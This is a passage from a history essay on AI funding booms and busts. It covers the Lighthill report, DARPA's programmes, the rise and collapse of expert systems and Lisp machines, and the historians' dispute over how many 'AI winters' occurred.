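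Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had produced respectable work, though less than researchers had hoped. He was much harsher about the bridge, arguing that twenty-five years of work had shown that programs succeeded only when people put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. The best chess programs played like good amateurs in English county clubs, but they judged positions with a formula written by people, so the computer contributed speed and reliability rather than intelligence. DENDRAL, one of his favourite successes, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and it too relied on careful study of a single subject. If general methods did not work, there was little reason to fund a general science of AI.

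He also compared AI with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with conventional control methods already landed aircraft better than pilots, and the British authorities had required its makers to show a failure rate below one in ten million. Work on pattern recognition, by contrast, could not yet compete with conventional methods.

The hardest case for Lighthill was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, later known as SHRDLU, which could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it and discussed it in a separate postscript. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method much further. He predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split up and its useful parts would join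 the fields they served.

Researchers' own forecasts helped Lighthill's case. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought the goal was as remote as ever, and he was right for the rest of the century. He was wrong that recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", since commercial cheque readers were reading handwritten digits by 1996.

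### The replies and the television debate

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, said the B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they had an immediate use or matched the human brain. He thought most of the ideas and programming languages used in the other two categories, including those Winograd relied on, had come from this work. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to make programs develop their own heuristics, but he saw no proof that it was impossible. But he thought much of the work in British laboratories was about seven years behind the Americans', and he advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately because there were too few good researchers.

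Michie objected strongly to that assessment. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, whose national effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot research he was criticising. Michie compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to test theories of aerodynamics. The comparison was well chosen, since Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics. Michie wrote that aircraft design and the study of birds are linked by aerodynamics, not by the building of wind tunnels. AI needed an equivalent theory of intelligence, though he admitted that this theory was still at a primitive stage.

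McCarthy, at Stanford, similarly argued that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems regardless of whether a person or a machine does it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also rejected the comparison with automatic landing, which depended on radio signals and a clear runway. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and avoid cows and potholes would need AI. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to deal with it.

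Both men accepted that programs needed detailed human knowledge, but they disagreed about what followed from that. Lighthill concluded that there was no general science to fund. McCarthy thought that finding out how to represent such knowledge was itself the general problem, and that researchers had to make progress on it before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves. McCarthy had the better scientific argument, but he could not give a funder a date by which the problem would be solved. He also conceded that some researchers published programs that did something new without explaining how they worked, and that inventors of supposedly general methods had made predictions that failed. He had himself bet £250 that a chess program would do better than amateur standard by 1978, and he lost.

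Other contributors were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and thought the label "artificial intelligence" did more harm than good. Longuet-Higgins agreed that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work. He also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research, so Bushell's description of him as firmly on Lighthill's side is a little too strong.

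In June 1973 the BBC filmed Michie, McCarthy and Gregory debating Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled trying to answer the charge of slow progress by pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy was "completely floored", and disappointed that the BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast, because viewers would have seen how quickly Lighthill was prepared to abandon a science. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and made considerable advances.

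### What British AI lost

Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the report. The effects are easiest to follow at Edinburgh, where a university committee reviewed the subject and reported in 1974. The university replaced its four-department School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department and moved Michie into a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The robotics group had recently built FREDDY II, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts, but after 1974 the new department concentrated on automated reasoning, models of the mind and children's learning. The department had only four academic staff when large-scale government support returned in 1983.

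Lighthill caused only part of this. The Edinburgh founders had fallen out before he was involved, and Howe says an earlier reorganisation had failed to reduce the tension. A sociologist quoted by Agar says other departments also resented the group's publicity and light teaching load. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh by allowing the university to sideline Michie. The same year, Needham and a colleague reviewed British AI and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests the department had not been flourishing.

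Some valuable research survived. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language based on logic that later influenced Japan's national computing project. Alan Bundy tried to control the combinatorial explosion directly, with programs that reasoned about how to search for solutions to mathematical problems. The department also began teaching undergraduates in 1974, which gave AI a more ordinary and secure place in the university.

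### The Mansfield Amendment

The United States restricted funding first. In November 1969 Congress included in its military procurement act a provision named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. It barred the Defense Department from using the money for any research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Opposition to the Vietnam War was at its height, and many in Congress thought the military had too much influence over universities.

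The original provision dates from 1969, although some histories, including Haigh's, give the date as 1973. Haigh connects the law with ARPA's change of name to DARPA, in which the added D stands for Defense, but that change came in 1972. In 1970 Congress relaxed the rule, so that a project needed only a potential relationship to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. The strict version therefore applied for only one budget year, and 1973 is better understood as when its consequences were becoming visible.

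The amendment still mattered, because officials had learned that Congress might ask them to justify basic research. Haigh describes how the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, increasingly took over responsibility for such research, while DARPA grants came with more conditions. McCarthy thought the amendment pushed laboratories towards short-term projects. He wrote in 1990 that people still talked about what one major American institution had done before the amendment, but that its later projects had "sunk without a trace". The change most hurt the few laboratories that had been getting large grants with little scrutiny. Elsewhere, the number of people interested in AI kept growing.

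### The speech-understanding programme

ARPA kept funding AI but increasingly wanted results it could measure. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech. A committee led by Allen Newell set the targets. A system should accept sentences from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of them. Processing should take no more than a few times the length of the speech on a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions per second, far faster than the machines the researchers had.

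Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met these targets in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, used mainly to request documents from a collection, and it correctly interpreted about 95 per cent of test sentences from five speakers. Its designers combined every permitted sentence into one network of about 15,000 states, each linked to an expected sound. As Harpy processed a recording, it followed many paths through the network at once and dropped those that scored much worse than the best. This kept the search small enough to finish, though it occasionally risked discarding the right answer. Harpy needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, well within the target. A computer running 0.4 million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a common research machine of the time, would take 70 seconds to process each second of speech.

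This result was much better than Lighthill's report had given reason to expect. He had written that programs could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was exceedingly small, such as the ten digits. But much of Harpy's success came from its restricted grammar, which allowed an average of about 33 possible words at each point in a sentence. A rival system from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman allowed almost 200 and understood only about 44 per cent of its test sentences. The two tests also differed in other ways, so grammar may not explain the whole gap, but it clearly explains a large part of it.

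Unlike the machine-translation researchers of the 1950s, the speech researchers delivered what they had agreed to, but ARPA declined their proposal for another five years of work. The original programme had reached its planned end, and Harpy was still far from a system that soldiers or pilots could use. George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, also wanted AI projects to have definite military applications. The programme's targets had specified a vocabulary and an error rate, and meeting them did not show that the method would work for freer speech or that the military would want the result.

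### Lighthill's influence outside Britain

Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, gives a personal account in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He remembers the report as having drastically reduced AI funding around the world. Howe thinks academics in the United States lost confidence too, but to a lesser extent. McCarthy supposed that the report had done little harm except to Britain's competitive position. Haigh considers it unclear whether the report led to an international collapse.

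American researchers took Lighthill's report seriously. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others wrote to Flowers about it, and Agar lists another letter from one of Nilsson's colleagues two weeks later. The letters show that American laboratories knew of the report, but not that it changed what American officials did. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment almost two years before Flowers approached Lighthill, and ARPA kept paying for speech research for three years after the report came out. Neither Bundy nor Howe names a foreign agency that cut its funding because of the report. Lighthill may have given sceptical officials abroad a respectable argument, but American politics and ARPA's own priorities are enough to explain the American restrictions.

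## 1980 to 1993: the expert-systems boom and its collapse

Lighthill saw AI's dependence on detailed human knowledge as a reason not to fund a general science of AI, but Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of DENDRAL's developers, took it as a reason to collect such knowledge and sell it. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a good professional. Companies liked the idea because professionals are scarce and expensive, and governments began to worry that another country would exploit it first.

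### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that applies them, which programmers call the inference engine. Suppose a computer maker wants to check its customers' orders. A specialist might supply three rules:

1. If an order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and the cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
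3. If a controller is in a slot and a disk drive has no connection to it, add a cable and connect them.

A customer orders a computer, a cabinet with one free slot and a disk drive. The inference engine compares these facts with the "if" part of every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 2 now matches, and the engine gives the controller a slot. That makes rule 3 match, and the engine adds a cable. After that no rule matches, so the engine stops. It concludes that the order lacked a controller and a cable, and it can also show where both should go.

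This method, forward chaining, works from facts to a conclusion. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and searches for rules and facts that would support it. With either method, a programmer can add a rule without rewriting the engine, and can list the rules used to reach any answer.

The three rules will fail if the company starts selling disk drives with built-in controllers, because rule 1 will then add an unnecessary second controller. The program cannot detect the mistake because nothing in it represents what a controller is for. A person has to notice the error and change the rule.

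### XCON at Digital Equipment

A typical order for Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC's) VAX-11/780 computer contained about 90 components, from a range of 420. Customers often chose parts that did not work together or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed production, and DEC had failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs.

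In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on an expert system to configure DEC's computer orders. He called it R1 (McDermott, 1980), and DEC called it XCON. After five or six days of tuition and repeated reading of two manuals, he wrote a version with fewer than 200 configuration rules. It handled the simplest orders but made many mistakes on complex ones. For the next four months, specialists pointed out its errors, and McDermott corrected the faulty rules or split them into more precise ones. By June 1980 R1 had 772 rules. Histories usually give the figure as 480, which counts only the configuration rules.

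In late 1979 six specialists examined the program's configurations for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. McDermott corrected the rules and reran the orders, and all 50 were right. The second run was a weak test because he had just fixed the rules for those orders, but the first showed that the program was already close to usable.

XCON also avoided the combinatorial explosion. On average, three rules could follow any given rule, and a straightforward order took about 800 steps, so blindly trying sequences would have been hopeless. But the rules' conditions were so specific that a matching rule was almost always a correct next step. Only one part of the job, arranging modules along one of the computer's data channels, sometimes required trying several possibilities. An average order took two and a half minutes of computer time. People had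 worked out in advance what to do in each situation, as in the successes Lighthill had praised.

DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. A university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives a figure of $25 million and reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

The program was also expensive to maintain. Polit, a DEC employee, describes the handover from Carnegie Mellon in *R1 And Beyond*. Most of the engineers who took over XCON were not AI experts, and none knew the language McDermott had used. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course for such staff, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

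The work of maintaining XCON grew with the program. XCON had 2,500 rules by the time Polit wrote and 6,200 a few years later, and DEC kept changing its products. Wright (1993), in a paper on a similar program at AT&T, reports that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. At the upper figure, 3,100 of the 6,200 rules would change each year, or about twelve every working day. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

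Even at a generous $200,000 per person, those 59 people would have cost about $12 million a year, so XCON was probably still a good investment. But DEC was an unusually suitable customer. It had a steady stream of similar orders, it designed the components itself, and its engineers had worked with university AI laboratories for years. Other companies that read about the savings had few of these advantages.

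### The government programmes

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government ran with the country's computer makers, did the most to start the international race. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins describes its aim as new hardware and AI software that would find out what a user wanted and then do it. The organisers chose the logic-based language Prolog for the software and gave themselves ten years.

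Feigenbaum used the project to argue for American spending. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing and called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. He had co-founded two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Phillips (1999) writes that Feigenbaum aimed to scare his readers into action and succeeded, though his warning turned out to be unfounded.

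A New York Times article of June 1992, which Watkins reprints, reported that the Japanese government had spent $400 million on the project and that the project had missed many of its goals. Computer makers did not want the technology because the industry had moved in another direction since 1982, and the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The clearest benefit was that hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers had learned advanced computer science.

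Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, in which government and industry shared the cost of research on knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech technology. Phillips thinks the programme strongly revived British AI after the lean decade that followed Lighthill's report. But it led to fewer start-ups than similar research did in the United States, which she attributes to Britain's business culture.

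In the United States, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military applications, including a vehicle that could drive itself. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, and they also funded research on faster hardware. The programme was therefore an expensive test of the idea that slow computers were the main thing holding AI back. Work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Budget cuts also reduced the programme, which makes the results harder to interpret. They still give some reason to think that the methods of the day needed more than faster computers, but they are little evidence of what other methods could do with such computers.

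The most ambitious attempt to improve on expert systems was Cyc, which Doug Lenat led at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that coding an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years, and that the program could then learn the rest by reading.

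Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those figures look more like the resources of the whole consortium. If 400 people had worked on Cyc, they would have put in Lenat's 2,000 person-years within five years, but the project spent about ten at MCC. The finishing date kept moving. The original estimate was ten years, in 1989 Lenat's team expected to need five more, and in 1999 a consumer product was still about ten years away. MCC ended its support in 1994, and Lenat continued the work at his own company. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules but did not become the general learner he had planned.

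### Start-ups and Lisp machines

Private funding for AI, about $1 billion in 1985, helped pay for a rush of new expert-system companies. One founder recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrating their products in the exhibition hall at the main American AI conference in 1984. Large companies also built systems for their own use. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) includes cases from IBM, Toyota, American Express and Nippon Life.

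Forecasts far exceeded sales. In 1986, predictions for the size of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenues at around $400 million, but cautions that even reputable publications gave very different numbers for the same year.

Some of the money went into hardware. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that labels each piece of data with its type. This makes experimental programs easy to build and change, but slow on ordinary computers. In 1974, researchers at MIT built a prototype computer designed for Lisp. Later versions had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools, years before these became common.

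Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics began selling such computers in the early 1980s, and LMI's first ones cost $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox soon joined them. By 1986 the market was worth $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58 per cent of it. Phillips thinks hype accounted for a lot of Symbolics's sales, and that many buyers did not know what to do with the machines.

### The 1984 panel and the phrase "AI winter"

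The panel at which Drew McDermott described his worst case, a collapse of both funding and business, was part of the same 1984 conference. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* (2021) gives the popular account, in which the term "AI winter" first appeared at this meeting and two leading researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, warned business that enthusiasm was out of control. The transcript by McDermott and colleagues differs from this account. In it, McDermott indicates that the phrase was already in use. Minsky was not a panellist, and the transcript mentions him only because another speaker had met him at a seminar that week, though he may have given a warning elsewhere at the conference. Schank was on the panel, but he talked about "doomsday" and "dark ages".

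Schank worried about large companies that were setting up AI groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, who would then turn against research. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", whereas the popular account describes a winter as a chain reaction that passes from researchers to the press and then to funders.

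John McDermott, the developer of XCON, was also on the panel and disagreed. He thought customers who expected too much would simply become better informed, provided some systems were useful. But when someone in the audience asked for successful examples other than XCON, he could name several but not say how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had dropped speech research in the 1970s, he put the chances of anything similar happening again at "nil".

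A visitor from one of the fifty largest American companies said that his group was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". People were therefore changing the labels during the boom to keep expectations down.

### Why the market collapsed

Expert systems were brittle, or unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, as the disk drive with a built-in controller illustrates. A program that reasoned from how disk drives work might have coped with a new model. But *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that systems which reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large real-world tasks, so most others relied on ready-made tactics. Brittleness was therefore partly a result of slow computers. Even with faster ones, somebody would have had to write down the principles, and the history of Cyc suggests that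 this could take a long time.

Maintenance was also a problem, because a system that was right when a company installed it could be wrong a year later. According to *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry, few expert systems had thousands of rules, so most customers had less to maintain than DEC did. But companies that had bought the software to save on experts still had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, whose wages had risen because of a shortage. The savings could be small, since many systems automated only a fraction of a job. Senator gives the example of doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis.

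Much of the industry sold expert-system "shells", which were inference engines with no rules in them. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had made an early one, Emycin, by removing the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections. A shell could in principle serve any business, but it was the wrong product to sell because most of the cost of an expert system was in collecting the rules, which the buyer still had to pay for. Most shells were also written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and were hard to connect to company databases. The sellers ended up doing much of the work as consultants. Their investors pressed them to sell products instead, because consulting revenue grows only as fast as a firm can hire, while an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make.

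Supplying the rules did not save Palladian Software either. The company raised more than $20 million and sold finished programs for financial and manufacturing decisions. In 1987 it charged $136,000 for a copy of its manufacturing program. Later that year it sold the whole product to a competitor, Carnegie Group, for $30,000, and by 1990 Carnegie was selling a version for personal computers at $4,000 a copy. Palladian's founder later thought the company had stayed with Lisp and its expensive hardware for too long.

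The rapid progress of ordinary computers helped cause the bust for makers of Lisp machines, which lost to cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun. A specialised chip is worth its higher price only while it stays well ahead. If ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months, a machine that runs Lisp five times faster loses its lead in about three and a half years unless its maker improves it just as quickly. Sun could spread development costs over far more customers than Symbolics could. Tom Knight, who helped design the original MIT machine, still considered a Symbolics computer much the better tool, but it cost about twice as much. Symbolics cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

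Around the time DARPA abandoned the vehicle, its leaders moved computer research towards high-performance machines for numerical work. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. This hurt companies as well as universities, because DARPA's research money had paid for a large part of what the AI firms sold. But the collapse had started before the cuts, as LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, months before DARPA gave up on the vehicle. Disappointing projects and a tighter budget are enough to explain DARPA's decision without Schank's angry company presidents.

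### How the worst case turned out

In 1984, Drew McDermott asked his audience to imagine the field in 1989. The table compares each part of his scenario with events up to the early 1990s.

| Worst case in 1984 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and moved its money elsewhere, but speech recognition progressed | Largely right |
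| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan leaves computing at once | The project ran until 1992 and missed many goals, and Japan then began another, Real World Computing | Half right |
| Every start-up fails | LMI went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993, and Palladian closed in 1989, but many others survived | Wrong |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989 and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991, but DEC and AT&T kept using expert systems | Partly right |
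| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get | Exaggerated |
| Everyone renames their projects | Many did, and some had started by 1984 | Largely right |

McDermott was right about the direction of events and several of the causes, but he imagined a sudden and total loss. Haigh therefore goes too far in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place just as McDermott had described. Most of the thirteen companies that Phillips profiled still existed in some form in 1999. She chose prominent firms, so smaller ones may well have survived less often.

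Companies that survived the bust often became much smaller or changed owners. The four best-known expert-system companies, which the press called the "Gang of Four", all survived. Logica, a British firm, bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and another company acquired Inference in 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

### Relational databases and the later life of rules

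Relational databases started out much like expert systems but fared much better. A relational database stores information in tables and lets users ask for the entries that meet a condition, such as all unpaid orders from March, without specifying how to find them. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial work on the technology. In both fields, critics doubted that the idea was practical, researchers built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close links to universities sold the results. But the database companies prospered, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

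Haigh attributes the difference mainly to skills, since most companies could not train or hire the people they needed to use expert systems well. Databases and expert-system shells both come empty, but a company already produces the orders, invoices and staff records that go into a database. To fill a shell, it needs a separate project to collect its specialists' reasoning and write it as rules. A database is also useful for many kinds of work, so its cost is easier to justify.

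Rules survived best as parts of other software. Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their products, and programmers came to call the expert-system shell a "rules engine". Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that rules also became central to network security. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more, and she took the title of her thesis from them.

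Some newer companies went back to XCON's original task. Stanford students who had learned about expert systems from Feigenbaum and his colleagues founded Trilogy in 1990 to help sales staff put together complicated orders. They wrote their software in C++, a widely used language, and built in much of the knowledge that customers needed. They also charged for consulting from early on. Trilogy's first big customer was Hewlett-Packard, which signed a deal worth $3.5 million. Hewlett-Packard was one of the workstation makers that had driven Lisp machines off the market.

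## How many AI winters historians count

Historians agree that an AI winter followed the expert-systems boom. They disagree about when it ended and whether there were earlier ones, and their counts range from one to four or more. The count matters because any claim that AI moves in cycles rests only on these few cases.

### The rival counts

Historians most often count two AI winters. The 2021 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* dated the major winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and some accounts now extend the second to 2000. The evidence is mostly financial: government agencies cut grants in the 1970s, and the market for AI products collapsed in the late 1980s. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, repeats the 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 dates only to argue that they do not fit every country.

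Haigh counts one winter, a slump of about two decades that began in the late 1980s. In *Communications of the ACM*, he writes that online summaries did more than scholarly histories to spread the idea of an earlier one. *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with him, traces that idea to former MIT insiders who, in the 1990s, looked back on the late 1970s as a time of "global retrenchment". Nobody on the panels of the mid-1980s had mentioned a previous winter. This is good evidence that the label came late, but weaker evidence about whether there was a slump in the 1970s, since people often name a period only after it is over.

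Howe, the Edinburgh researcher, also wrote of a single AI winter, but he meant the decade of lost confidence after the Lighthill report. That is a fair description of Britain. Nils Nilsson, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, remembered nearly the same years as "boomtimes". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes Nilsson's view that the boom lasted from about 1975 to 1985 and that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The career of Peter Hart, another SRI researcher, shows how both men could be right. When ARPA's money for SRI's robot project ran out, Hart turned to expert systems, and in 1983 he co-founded a company to sell services based on them.

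Longer lists add failures in particular parts of AI. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig call the years from 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality". During those years the American government stopped paying for machine translation, and funding for neural network research fell to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. Adding these two failures to the usual pair makes four winters. Some lists reach nine, but only by splitting the larger winters, for example by counting the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987 separately from DARPA's cuts in 1988.

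Other writers count booms. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) uses a scheme from the Japanese AI community, where the researcher Yutaka Matsuo described the 2010s as the third AI boom. The first ran from the 1950s into the 1960s, and the second was the expert-systems boom. Garvey's main evidence is what researchers promised and how their sponsors reacted. He puts the lowest point in 1996, when Kasparov beat Deep Blue four games to two. A chess match is a poor measure of a whole field, and Deep Blue won the rematch a year later. But counting booms has an advantage, because a list of winters leaves out any boom that ended well.

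### Haigh's figures

Haigh's case against a winter in the 1970s relies on two measures. One is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its annual growth rose from about 19 per cent before the Lighthill report to about 23 per cent after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing does not explain the rise. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

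His other measure comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which plots how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common during the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that, according to the same tool, the phrase appeared less than a third as often by 2010 as at its peak in the 1980s, and its use was still falling. Use of "expert systems", which had been just as common in the late 1980s, fell even faster. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By then, Haigh notes, researchers had spread out from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones. Neural-network researchers had held their own conference since 1987 and often avoided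 the AI label, so attendance may have fallen partly because people moved to meetings with other names.

Haigh also points to the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour. Feigenbaum and the speech researcher Raj Reddy shared it in 1994, and AI then went sixteen years without an award until Judea Pearl won in 2011 for his work on reasoning with probabilities. But such gaps are almost useless for dating winters. The previous gap, the eighteen years between Newell and Simon's award in 1975 and the one in 1994, includes the entire expert-systems boom. Awards also come long after the work. Pearl's was for research he had collected in a book in 1988, when the winter was just beginning.

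### Membership and money

None of these measures tracks grants. SIGART's bulletin described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them, and such people could join without depending on research grants. Word counts rise with criticism as well as enthusiasm, and several of the books that mentioned AI in those years attacked it.

Haigh accepts that elite laboratories suffered most from any slowdown at DARPA, but argues that most of the field worked elsewhere. Those laboratories had received most of ARPA's large AI budget, however, so cuts there could remove a large share of the world's AI funding while affecting a small share of its researchers. Garvey quotes Hans Moravec's recollection that DARPA wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is one researcher's memory of what officials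 said, but it fits the other accounts of the period.

A year-by-year total of AI grants in the 1970s would do much to settle the dispute. Haigh does not offer one, and Muehlhauser lists changes in funding among the questions he did not investigate. Haigh has shown that the AI community kept growing, but not whether its total funding fell. The British cuts were severe enough to count as a winter there. "Frost", the word TWiT uses for the elite laboratories' troubles, seems about right for the United States.

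University teaching also gives Haigh some support. The ACM's model curriculum of 1968 had 22 courses, including one on AI that it recommended mainly for master's students. By 1991, AI and robotics was one of ten subject areas that the ACM wanted every computer science student to cover, though in only nine lecture hours. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared after the 1980s or that established professors left in large numbers. The shortage of grants mattered more to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who had fewer opportunities.

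The table shows how each measure moved in the three periods that people have called winters or setbacks.

| Measure | 1966 to 1973 | 1974 to 1980 | 1987 to about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Fell for translation and neural networks | Fell in Britain and at elite American laboratories; total unknown | Fell in the United States |
| SIGART membership | Rose | Rose | No figures |
| "Artificial intelligence" in print | Rose, after a stall in the mid-1960s | Rose | Fell |
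| Conference attendance | No figures | No series; nearly 1,000 people at the main conference in 1977 | Fell until about 1999 |
| Place in university teaching | Rose | Rose | Rose at first; no sign of a later fall |
| Years with a Turing Award for AI | Two | One | One |
| Sales by AI companies | Little to sell | Little to sell | Fell |
| South Korean articles on AI and the brain | No figures | No figures | Rose |

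Only in the last period did grants, sales, attendance and public discussion fall together. That is why historians agree about it.

### Growth in South Korea

Even the agreed winter was not worldwide. Shin counted books and articles published in South Korea between 1981 and 2000 with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence". The number of articles generally rose through the supposed winter, and so did the number of books, though with some sharp drops. These keywords would also match work in medicine and neuroscience, so the counts probably overstate the growth of AI.

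Shin's account of what the researchers did is more convincing. In the mid-1980s, several of them returned from studying in the United States and founded South Korea's first AI association. With money from government and industry, they tried to make computers read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Many Hangul characters look alike, but people recognise them easily, which led some researchers to turn to neural networks. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, where researchers from twenty countries presented 300 papers. *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*, a later journal article, also describes these years as the foundation of the country's AI research.

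The association's chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, had warned in 1986 that the press was exaggerating a few successes. Shin thinks Kim and his colleagues had learned from the American disappointments of the 1970s. But *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* says that the field, which was prospering in South Korea in the 2010s, had not always done so. Haigh cites the Korean case as a reason to doubt that his figures apply outside the United States and Britain.

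### Did broken promises cause the winters?

Garvey's explanation is that researchers promised too much and lost credibility when they failed to deliver. Moravec described how this got worse over time. Researchers delivered much less than they had promised DARPA, but felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories and traced many predictions to their original sources. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was. In one notorious example, a 1970 *Life* magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

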